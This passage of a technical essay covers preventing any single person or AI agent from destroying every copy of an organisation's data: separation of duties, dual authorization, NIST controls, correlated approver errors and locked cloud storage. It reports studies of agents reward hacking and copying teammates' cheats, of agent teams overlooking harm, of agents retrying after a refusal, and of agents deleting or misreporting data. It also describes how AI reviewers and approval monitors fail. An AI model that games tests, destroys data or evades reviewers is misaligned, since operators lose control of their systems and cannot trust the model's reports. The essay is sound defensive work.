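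Static separation can also fail when someone changes roles partway through a task. Suppose Bob places an order, and the company then replaces his permission to order with permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can pay for his own order. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished tasks before anyone changes roles, or keeping a history for those tasks. With backups, an administrator could delete the snapshots on Monday, move to the backup team on Tuesday, and then delete the backups too.

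Static separation still seems the better foundation for protecting copies of data. A history-based rule might allow an administrator to delete any one copy of a database but not all of them. Enforcing it would require a system that tracks every deletion in every account and at every provider, and all the copies would then depend on that system. Simon and Zurko's objection is also weaker here. Staff handle purchase orders all day and may need to cover for each other, but hardly anyone's ordinary work requires the ability to destroy both a live database and its last backup.

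### Why checking for one person is easy

Testing the definition directly can take a very long time when k is large, because an auditor has to rule out every group of k − 1 people to show that a system is safe. Showing that it is unsafe only requires naming one such group and adding up its members' permissions.

Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete by relating it to set cover, the problem of deciding whether B sets from a given collection together contain every item on a list. If the items are permissions and each set is one user's access, a solution is a group of B users who can complete the task, and the system fails the rule for k = B + 1. Set cover is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The general problem is coNP-complete because it is the reverse problem of proving that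 no such group exists.

However, the check is difficult mainly when k is large. The time a straightforward check takes grows exponentially with k but only polynomially with the number of users and roles. With 1,000 users, k = 2 means checking 1,000 individuals, k = 3 means 499,500 pairs, and k = 4 means about 166 million groups of three. The single-actor test is the case k = 2, so a program can check each principal in turn to see whether it has all the access needed. Even a company with hundreds of thousands of principals could do this routinely.

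Showing that a set of mutually exclusive roles will always be enough is much harder, because the proof has to cover every way the company might assign people to roles in the future. Li and colleagues proved that this question is coNP-complete even when the exclusions apply only to pairs of roles and the aim is only to stop one person. Programs for solving logic problems can often handle such questions in practice. When k is 2, a simpler option is for the company to compute everyone's actual permissions before each change takes effect and refuse any change that would let one principal complete the task.

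### Many routes to the same loss

A purchasing fraud needs the permissions for one task, but an actor trying to destroy an organisation's means of recovery must make every copy unusable, and can usually choose between several ways of doing it. The actor could delete a stored backup, destroy its only encryption key, or close the account that contains it. A rule that covers only the delete command does not prevent the other two.

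The definition can cover this if the organisation writes one policy for each combination of routes. Li and colleagues allow for a set of policies and call a system safe only if it satisfies all of them. With three copies and four ways to destroy each, the organisation would need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies, which would be tedious to write and easy to get wrong.

A single principal can carry out one of the 64 combinations exactly when it can complete at least one of the four routes for each copy. The program therefore needs only 12 checks per principal. It can stop as soon as it finds a copy that the principal cannot destroy by any route, because that copy would survive anything the principal did alone. However, any route missing from the program's list will make the system look safer than it is.

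### Counting the access a principal can reach

Li and colleagues assume that permissions are unrelated, so that holding one never gives the holder another. This suits their mathematics but doesn't fit a modern cloud account. In practice, some permissions exist to grant others, as in the case of O'Hara and file X.

What the test should count is reachable access, meaning everything a principal could do after using its present access to get more. A program can work this out by repetition:

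1. Start with the permissions that the principal holds directly.
2. Add the permissions of every token or password it can read, and of every role it can assume.
3. If it can change access rules, add whatever it could grant to itself or to an account it controls.
4. If it controls a machine or program that runs under another identity, add that identity's permissions too.
5. Go back to the second step with the larger set, and stop when a full pass adds nothing.

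The procedure always ends because it can only add items from a finite list. The organisation then applies the definition to the final set instead of the direct permissions. At PocketOS, the agent would have passed a check of the permissions it needed for its task. Checking its reachable access would have revealed the problem at the second step, but only if somebody had listed the stray token and everything it could do. The inventory is therefore likely to be the hard part.

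Several principals may also belong to one person. An engineer might have an everyday account, an administrator account, a token on a laptop and an agent that follows the engineer's instructions. Simon and Zurko say that systems should group each user's principals together, because duties have to be separated between users and not just between principals. The test should therefore treat the engineer's four identities as one actor. Otherwise one person could satisfy a two-person rule by using two accounts.

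When k is more than 2, the program should pool each group's access before repeating the steps above, because two people may reach more together than the sum of what each can reach alone. For example, one may know an account's password while the other carries the security key that it also requires.

### Three principals and three copies

Consider a company that keeps its customer records in a live database, in nightly snapshots in the same cloud account, and in a daily backup in a separate account. The separate account has its own sign-in system and its own encryption key. Three principals have access to these copies:

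- A deployment agent releases new versions of the company's software. It can change or delete the live database but has no access to the snapshots or the separate account, and it cannot edit access rules.
- A platform administrator has full control of the main account, including the servers on which the agent runs.
- A backup operator has full control of the separate account and can read the live database in order to copy it, but can't change it.

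Only the agent or the administrator can destroy the live database. Only the administrator can destroy the snapshots, and only the operator can destroy the separate backup. Nobody can destroy all three, so the company passes the single-actor test.

The company next checks each pair to find the smallest group that could destroy everything. The agent and the administrator together can't touch the separate backup, and the agent and the operator together can't touch the snapshots. The administrator and the operator can destroy all three copies, so the smallest group has two members. The company meets the definition for k = 2 but not for k = 3.

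Suppose the separate account keeps running out of space. The operator, tired of clearing it by hand, gives the agent permission to delete backups there. The operator intends the agent to delete only old backups, but the permission covers all of them.

| Principal | Copies it could destroy before the change | Copies it can destroy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment agent | Live database | Live database and separate backup |
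| Platform administrator | Live database and snapshots | All three, by using the agent's credential |
| Backup operator | Separate backup | Separate backup |

The administrator controls the agent's servers and can take the credential that the agent uses in the separate account. This reduces the smallest group from two members to one, the administrator, whose own permissions did not change. A thief who broke into the administrator's account would have the same reach. A check of direct permissions would pass, because only the agent has gained permissions and it still can't delete the snapshots.

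The operator could withdraw the agent's permission to delete backups and have the storage service delete them automatically at a set age instead. The smallest group would then go back to two. Either way, the operator should recompute the table and add a row for anyone this simple version leaves out, such as the cloud provider's staff.

### Dual authorization, step by step

The company in the example protects its data by giving different people control of different copies. It can also divide a single action between people. Under dual authorization, the action runs only after two authorised parties approve it. Some organisations extend this to a quorum of m approvers out of n, though the action can't run when too few approvers are available.

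Suppose every deletion in the separate account now needs approval from both the backup operator and the finance director. If the agent keeps its new permission, it can only request a deletion there. An administrator who takes the agent's credential can still destroy the live database and the snapshots, but needs both approvers to delete the last backup, so the smallest group that can destroy every copy now has three members. This holds only if the administrator can't access the approvers' sign-ins. In many companies, the same administrator also manages everyone's laptop, which could provide that access.

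The procedure starts when the agent finds that storage is nearly full and sends an approval service a request to delete the backup made on 3 March. The service is either part of the storage system or a separate program that alone has permission to delete. If the agent also had that permission, it could skip the procedure.

The service then shows the approvers the exact action. It should look up the target itself rather than repeat the agent's description, which may be mistaken, as it was when the agent at DataTalks.Club proposed `terraform destroy`. A useful display would list each item due for deletion by name, because an approver can learn almost nothing from a volume identifier alone. It would also show whether each item belongs to production, what else the provider would delete along with it, and which copies would remain.

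Next, each approver decides separately and signs in with a separate credential. The service has to refuse a second approval from the same person under another account, and it should not count the requester as an approver. The approvals may arrive in any order as long as both follow the request. The separation is dynamic because the operator may request one deletion and approve a different one. It is harder to establish that two approvers judge the request independently than that they have separate passwords.

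An approval also needs an expiry time, perhaps an hour. Approvers might agree to delete a March backup when there are 30 newer ones. If somebody used that approval six weeks later, after a failure had ruined the newer backups, the deletion would destroy the last good copy. For the same reason, the service should cancel the approvals if anything in the request changes.

When both approvals are in, the service carries out the deletion itself. It first checks that the target and the remaining copies have not changed since the approvers saw them, then runs the approved command once. A common shortcut is to give the requester a temporary credential that can delete backups for the next hour, but this would let the requester make any number of deletions after the approvers had agreed to only one.

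Finally, the service records who made the request, what it displayed, who approved, when, and what happened. The record should be kept in storage that neither the requester nor the approvers can edit. Without this record, nobody could later tell an approved mistake from a deletion that bypassed the procedure.

The approval service can delete backups, which makes it a powerful new principal. Anyone who can change its code, edit the list of approvers or create fake user accounts can supply both approvals alone. The company therefore has to include the service and its administrators in the single-actor test. Changes to the list of approvers should need the same two approvals as a deletion.

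### What the American standards require

NIST describes both kinds of control in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. AC-5 is the general control on separation of duties, and AC-3(2) calls for dual authorization of whichever privileged commands or other actions an organisation chooses. NIST says that dual authorization reduces the risk from insiders and that organisations should consider rotating the approvers so that they have less opportunity to collude. It also says organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. That concern seldom applies to deleting a backup.

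CP-9(7) applies the same idea to recovery. As myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction* reproduces it, the control requires dual authorization before anyone deletes or destroys backup information specified by the organisation. Two qualified people must carry out the task, with enough skill to judge whether the proposed deletion follows the organisation's policies. This is stricter than counting approvals, since a second person who clicks "approve" without understanding the request would not qualify. But the control does not specify how a system should display the action or when an approval should expire, so two products could both claim to meet it and offer quite different protection.

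Organisations do not have to adopt the whole catalogue. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, defines baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST assigns the relevant controls to these baselines as follows.

| Control | Subject | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Separation of duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-3(2) | Dual authorization for chosen commands and actions | No | No | No |
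| CP-9 | System backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CP-9(7) | Dual authorization for deleting backups | No | No | No |
| CM-5(4) | Dual authorization for system changes | No | No | No |
| AU-9(5) | Dual authorization for audit information | No | No | No |

CP-9(7) isn't in any of NIST's three security baselines or in its separate privacy baseline. nist-mapper's *System Backup (CP-9)*, an independent index of the controls, also lists it in none of the security baselines. The high baseline requires organisations to test their backups, store critical information separately and transfer copies to another site. An organisation could do all of this and still leave one administrator able to delete every copy, unless it also used AC-5 to separate that duty. This finding covers only NIST's own baselines, because controls for American national security systems are selected under a different instruction, CNSS's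 *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

NIST's baselines do not address insider threats or skilled, persistent attackers, so their omission of CP-9(7) does not mean that NIST considers the control useless. NIST advises organisations that face either threat to add controls from the catalogue. An agent with permission to delete production data is arguably like an insider, because it has legitimate access and may do harm with it. An organisation that runs such agents therefore has good reason to add CP-9(7).

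NIST also accepts that small organisations may not have enough staff to separate duties, and lets them use more frequent auditing, targeted training or stronger screening of personnel instead. This is a reasonable compromise for payments, since an audit may uncover a false invoice while the money is still recoverable. It is a poor substitute for backups, because an auditor who finds that somebody deleted the last copy can't bring it back. Training and screening do even less against a stolen token. A one-person business can't separate its owner from the owner's own data, but it can keep the owner's agent away from the backup, for instance by storing one copy in an account whose password is never entered or stored on the computer that runs the agent.

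## Do two approvals count as two when agents or hurried people give them?

An approval service can check that two approvals came from two accounts, but not whether the second approver would have caught the first one's mistake, which is the reason for having a second approver. If both rely on the same misleading description, or both click "approve" to get back to their work, the service still records two approvals, although they amount to roughly one judgement.

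### The arithmetic of a second approval

Suppose each of two approvers wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p. If their errors are independent, both approve it with probability p². At p = 5% this is 0.25%, or one harmful request in 400.

In practice approvers tend to fail on the same requests, because some requests are more misleading than others. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 when one approver's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 when they always err together. An error is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1 − p), so the covariance of the two errors is r·p(1 − p), and the joint probability exceeds p² by exactly this amount:

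P(both wrongly approve) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

At p = 5% and r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.25% + 2.375%, or about 2.6%. Dividing the formula by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second approver repeats a mistake the first has made. The table uses p = 5% throughout.

| Correlation r | Both wrongly approve | Share of the first approver's mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
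| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

The second approval is still worth having at r = 0.5, because it roughly halves the error rate. But a company that assumed independence would expect it to cut the rate by a factor of 20. If the approvers have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

### Four pairs that may not amount to two

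Two approvals can depend on each other because one party can produce or steer the other's approval, or because both parties misjudge the same requests.

| Pair | Can one party produce or steer the other's approval? | Would both misjudge the same requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents on one model | Not if they have separate credentials and instructions | Often, since their training is identical |
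| An agent and a sub-agent it created | Yes, through the instructions and files it passes on | Often |
| An agent and the person whose credentials it uses | Yes, if those credentials are enough to approve | Makes no difference if the agent can give both approvals |
| An agent and a person who reads its summary | Partly, because the agent selects what the person sees | Yes, wherever the summary is wrong |

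Under the single-actor test, an agent that uses an engineer's credentials counts as the same actor as the engineer. The two count as separate approvers only if approval requires something the agent can't operate, such as a physical security key on a different device that displays the request.

A sub-agent may have its own credential and still be a poor check. The agent that created it writes its instructions, chooses what it reads, and may be able to create another sub-agent if the first refuses. The formula above also assumes one decision per request. If two approvers together let a harmful request through 2.6% of the time, and an agent can resubmit it to fresh reviewers ten times, the request has about a 23% chance of eventually being approved. Such retries are realistic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents by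 design look for another path after a refusal.

A person who approves a request based on an agent's summary is checking the agent's account of the request. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and validation people use to judge the action. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. The tools through which agents act were clearly visible in 40 of them, but the independence of the validation was clear in only 4. They could examine only what developers publish, so more systems may have independent checks. At DataTalks.Club, the owner and the agent shared a source of error even without a misleading summary, because both relied on the folder that held the swapped state file.

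### How often models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of r come from language models that grade text, because researchers can compare their verdicts with known answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio for two approvers with p = 8% and r = 0.56, who would both err 4.8% of the time instead of 0.64%.

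Using a second model from another company made almost no difference in that experiment. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Smaller models with openly published weights shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (r = 0.07), but they were right only about two-thirds of the time. At the study's average error rates, a leading model and a small one would both err about 4.8% of the time, against 5.3% for two leading models. Pairing a leading model with a small one would therefore give an organisation very little extra protection, and the small model would refuse perhaps a third of legitimate requests.

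Other studies also find substantial correlation, though their results differ on how much using a different model family helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 configurations of judges on product data and found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more of the same errors when they shared characteristics or were more accurate. If the trend with accuracy continues, better approvers will make fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining mistakes will be shared.

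Adding approvers has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation between models was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of those.

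*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a task closer to an approver's work, because the models had to find faults. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 and missed 65. This useful gain may partly reflect GPT-5.4's own ability, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A Claude sub-agent that saw the original request found 22% of the errors per session, while Claude in a new session that saw only the finished work found 27%, though the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant. Song used an automated program to match findings to errors and could not verify the records of the Claude reviews against raw output,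 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

None of these studies measured approvals of destructive commands. A request to delete a clearly labelled production backup may be easier to judge than a subtle fault in a tutorial, so p may be lower. But an attacker would look for wording that deceives both reviewers. If both are agents running the same model, an injected instruction that works on one will probably work on the other, so r for that request could be close to 1, whatever its average.

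### What happens when agents see each other's decisions

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

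Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automated check had accepted. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

Vaid then had another agent, running on the same model as the workers, review each submission. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats. This is good evidence that a reviewer can be useful even when it shares the workers' model, because spotting another agent's cheat is a different task from avoiding cheating. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated anyway.

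The safest inference for approvals is that a second approver shouldn't see the first one's verdict before deciding. This is an extrapolation, because Vaid measured cheating on code, not approval of deletions. The results also support giving each review to a new session. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The figure fell from 70% to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. The choice of model can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

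Agents can also leave the checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the patient safety and cost targets. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most 5 for two less capable models.

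Requiring approval for each part of the work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. The researchers tried giving every programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and sending everything to the manager. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to notice the harm, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable solution was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

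The explanation held less well in a second task, building a news recommender, where the gaps were also smaller (3 to 17 points). Both tasks involved a trade-off with no correct answer, unlike most requests to delete the last backup. Still, two approvers could easily divide a request in the same way. One might check that the command is valid and the other that storage is full, while neither asks what would be left to restore from.

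### People who approve out of habit

A person is an obvious second approver because people don't share a model's training, but they do get tired of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line.

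Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. In a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's researchers replaced a routine prompt partway through a coding session with one for a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. According to Hyrax, the share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

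Two people who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would both approve about 75% of them even if their errors were independent (r = 0). Anthropic ran the test while arguing for replacing these prompts, and testers paid to work on somebody else's project may care less about it than its owner would. An administrator protecting a company's backups could miss far fewer dangerous commands, though their performance would probably still decline over a session.

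In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found people to be more discriminating. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 who had to approve or reject every action let through about 94% of the required actions and 40% of the excessive ones. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Some of the excessive actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and nothing real was at stake. But participants saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, so fatigue and cryptic commands can't explain the result.

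### The case for agent reviewers

An agent reviewer reads every request and doesn't tire. In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate stayed steady throughout the session. Pik (2026), of the security company Backslash, explains that this reviewer sees the user's request and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning. Mistakes in that reasoning should therefore be less likely to sway the reviewer, even when both use similar models.

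OpenAI has built something similar for its coding agent, Codex, which can work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who decides on a request without changing what the agent may do without asking.

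These reviewers have limits that matter for backups. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its reviewer may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or the reviewer lacks context about the environment. A reviewer that doesn't know which volume holds production data could make the same mistake as the agent at PocketOS. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in another of Anthropic's tests, the system missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also quotes Anthropic's caution that the system is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

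Pairing an agent reviewer with a person helps only as much as the person's attention allows. If the agent misses 11% of dangerous commands and a habitual approver misses 86.4%, about 9.5% would get past both even if their errors were independent. The order of decisions also matters. In another group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer correctly referred all seven excessive actions to users, who then approved 46% of them. Under dual authorization, the users could not have overruled the reviewer's objection.

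### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued guidance that recommends dividing duties between agents. The agencies suggest roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They don't define the roles, but the names suggest that one agent plans, another gathers information, and a third makes changes. They recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes actions. Their examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include deleting critical records.

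Separate roles limit each agent's permissions, so they are easy to defend without an experiment. But a Reader can still pass a false report to the Orchestrator, and the agencies describe a scenario in which downstream agents accept made-up output as true.

The evidence for approval by several agents is more mixed. The reviewers in Vaid's and Anthropic's tests caught most of what they should have, but the approval schemes that Srinivasan and colleagues tried did not reliably help. This may be because the successful reviewers answered a narrow question about a specific submission or command. The guidance doesn't require the agents to use different models or evidence, so an organisation could follow it with three copies of one agent reading the same log. The agencies do recognise that a compromised agent may exploit consensus mechanisms.

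Requiring a person to approve high-stakes actions seems right, mainly because a person can consult sources that the agents can't alter. Judging by the approval figures, a person who answers one more routine prompt would add little. The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary. What happened at PocketOS supports this advice, since an agent that guesses a deletion affects only staging would presumably also classify it as low-stakes. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so their rule for high-stakes actions is best read as a backstop.

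### When a second approval adds protection

A second approval counts only if the requester can't produce it. The requesting agent must not have access to the approver's credential, and it must not be able to create the approver, write its instructions or choose its replacement. A refusal should also end the request unless a person outside the process reopens it. Jarmak warns that when a review is only advisory, the action can still go ahead after a rejection.

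The approvers should also work from different evidence. One could check the request against the storage system's inventory, while the other confirms with the data's owner that the deletion is intended. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer, and one should be explicitly responsible for checking that a usable copy would remain. Using a different model for an agent reviewer is a worthwhile extra precaution, but the measured correlations are too high for it to be the only difference.

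A human approver needs a clear display and few enough requests to read each one properly. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people use judgement when they can see what an agent intends to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone.

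An organisation can measure how often both approvers make the same mistake by planting harmful requests aimed at disposable copies. Suppose it sends 200 of them to both approvers, and each wrongly approves 20, including 12 that both approve. Then p is 10% and the joint rate is 6%, compared with 1% if the approvers were independent. Solving the formula for r gives (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56. The 12 requests that both approved are the most useful result, because they are likely to reveal what the two approvers have in common.

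## How is a protected tier built so that even an administrator cannot erase it?

Even careful approvers can agree to delete the last backup under an approval process. A protected tier prevents this for a set time. It is storage for critical recovery material, kept under separate authority, where nobody can delete or alter a copy early, including the people who run the tier. They can't undo their own mistakes either, so an organisation has to choose with some care what it puts there.

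### What belongs in the tier

Records that nobody could recreate clearly belong in the protected tier, such as a shop's orders or the two and a half years of coursework that DataTalks.Club nearly lost. But restarting a service takes more than its database. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), a regularly updated set of baseline defences, calls for backups of applications and settings as well as data, synchronised so that a restore returns everything to the same moment. ANSSI's *IT Backup* (2023), a guide from the French cybersecurity agency, adds a backup of the backup system, including the software for a minimal installation, the catalogue of saved items, the procedures for importing backups and encryption keys, and a list of the hardware that a recovery site would need.

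A workable rule is to include an item if a critical service can't restart without it and the organisation couldn't recreate it in time from the rest of the tier or from an independent source. "In time" means within the recovery time target. A source is independent only if a principal that could destroy the original can't destroy the source too. For an online shop, the rule might give these answers:

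| Item | In the tier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and customer records | Yes | Nobody else has them |
| Key that decrypts the backups | Yes, stored apart from them | The backups are useless without it |
| Staff accounts, roles and permissions | Yes | Somebody has to be able to sign in and run the restored service |
| Infrastructure definitions, including Terraform's state file | Yes | Rebuilding servers and networks from memory would take too long |
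| Audit logs | Yes | They help to show when the damage began |
| Product photographs | No, if the suppliers keep the originals | The shop can ask for them again |
| Search index | No | Software can rebuild it from the product database |

The encryption key needs to be stored apart from the backup because a thief who finds them together can read everything. ANSSI recommends a dedicated backup server and store for systems that hold secrets, such as key vaults and staff directories. It also asks organisations to decide who holds the keys and how to back them up, ideally offline. As a cheap offline backup, NCSC suggests printing the master key as text or a QR code and keeping the paper in a safe.

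After an incident, audit logs may be the best evidence of when the damage began, and therefore of which copy to restore. They are easy to forget because most services run without them. They are also a natural target, and the Five Eyes agencies give the example of a patching agent that deletes firewall logs. At its second maturity level and above, the Australian Signals Directorate expects organisations to protect event logs from unauthorised modification and deletion.

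An organisation has reason to limit what it puts in the tier, even though including everything would be simpler. Until a copy's lock expires, the organisation has to pay to store it, even if it turns out to be worthless, and can't remove personal data that should never have been stored there. Every extra copy could also be stolen, and ANSSI advises protecting backups as strongly as the same data in production. A large, unsorted tier could also slow a restore, because staff would have to search it for the few items that matter.

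### How a lock works on Amazon S3

Immutable storage keeps a record from being altered or deleted before a set date. Engineers also call it write once, read many (WORM) storage. A widely used example is Object Lock, a feature of Amazon S3, the AWS service that stores files (called objects) in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the feature works only in buckets with versioning turned on, which means that S3 keeps each upload under the same name as a separate version with its own identifier.

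The lock applies to one version of a file, not to the file name. S3 stores a retain-until date with that version and blocks its permanent deletion until then. An administrator can set the date directly or give the bucket a default retention period, which S3 adds to the time of each upload.

Suppose the default retention period is 30 days and a shop uploads orders.db on 1 June. S3 locks that version until 1 July. On 10 June ransomware encrypts the shop's files and uploads an unreadable orders.db under the same name. The lock doesn't block new uploads, so S3 stores the bad file as a new version and locks it until 10 July. It doesn't replace the good version from 1 June, which stays locked until 1 July.

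An ordinary delete request to S3 names the file but not a version. S3 returns "200 OK", the standard success code, and places a delete marker on top of the file. The file then looks deleted, but S3 has removed no data, and anyone with the right permission can still retrieve the earlier version by its identifier. A permanent delete request has to name a version, and if that version is locked, S3 rejects the request with an "access denied" error. According to an AWS support article, automatic clean-up rules can also hide a locked version but not permanently remove it.

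An agent that sends an ordinary delete request and gets "200 OK" back could reasonably but wrongly report that the backup is gone, much as Replit's agent was wrong about SaaStr's rollback. Anyone investigating a loss should therefore list the versions in a bucket before concluding anything from the visible files.

### Governance mode and compliance mode

S3 has two modes for a retention period, and a separate lock called a legal hold that has no end date.

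| Lock | Who can delete the version early? | Who can weaken the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | No user, including the root user | No user; it is only possible to extend the period |
| Legal hold | No user while the hold is on | Anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them |

In S3's governance mode, deleting a locked version early requires a special permission and a request header that overrides the lock. AWS's web console includes this header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete the version there without explicitly requesting an override.

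A principal with full control of an account will normally have the bypass permission or be able to grant it to itself. Governance mode should stop an ordinary backup program or a narrowly limited agent, but it doesn't help an organisation pass the single-actor test if the administrator can also reach every other copy. A legal hold has the same limitation, since an administrator can remove it and then delete the file.

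Only compliance mode binds administrators. No user can delete the version, shorten its retention period or change its mode, including the root user, which has complete control of an AWS account. The only exception AWS documents is closing the whole account. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first, which is sensible because a typing error in compliance mode could last for years.

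Even in compliance mode, protection depends on the retention period set at upload. The bucket's retention period is only a default, and an upload to S3 can override it with its own. A hijacked backup program with permission to set retention could therefore upload copies whose locks expire the next day. An administrator can set minimum and maximum periods in the bucket's policy. Both are worth setting, because without a maximum, an attacker or a faulty script could lock huge amounts of junk for decades. An administrator could later loosen the policy for new uploads, but versions already under a compliance lock keep their expiry dates.

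### Locks at Google Cloud and Snowflake

In Google's equivalent, according to Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, an administrator sets a retention period on a bucket, and nobody can delete or replace an object in it until the object is older than that period. The rule also covers objects already in the bucket. If the administrator sets a one-year period, a one-month-old file cannot be deleted for another 11 months, but a two-year-old file gets no protection because it is already past the limit.

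At this stage an administrator can still shorten or remove the retention period. Locking the policy is a separate, irreversible step. After that, the period can only be lengthened, and nobody can delete the bucket until every object in it has reached the end of the retention period. Google Cloud also refuses to destroy encryption keys in its key service while they protect unexpired objects in a locked bucket, so an administrator cannot make the data unreadable that way. The maximum period is 100 years, so the number should be checked carefully before the policy is locked.

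Some databases can lock their own backups. *General availability of WORM backups* (2025), a December release note from the cloud database company Snowflake, introduced backups with a retention lock. An administrator groups the backups of a table, a schema (a named group of tables) or a whole database into a set, then attaches a policy with a schedule, an expiry period and, optionally, the lock. According to Snowflake's *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage*, with the lock on, no role can delete an unexpired backup, not even the account administrator, and Snowflake's own support staff can't remove the lock. Nobody can delete the schema, database or account that contains such a backup either. Snowflake warns customers to plan carefully because they may face unexpected charges for storage they can't delete.

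These backups are quick and cheap because Snowflake doesn't copy the data. It stores tables in files that never change, so a backup only needs to record which files made up the table at the time. Snowflake then keeps those files for as long as an unexpired backup refers to them. This should protect well against a mistaken or malicious command, but the backup and the live table share the same files in the same cloud region, so anything that damages the files themselves could damage both. Snowflake therefore expects customers worried about losing a region to replicate their accounts to another one.

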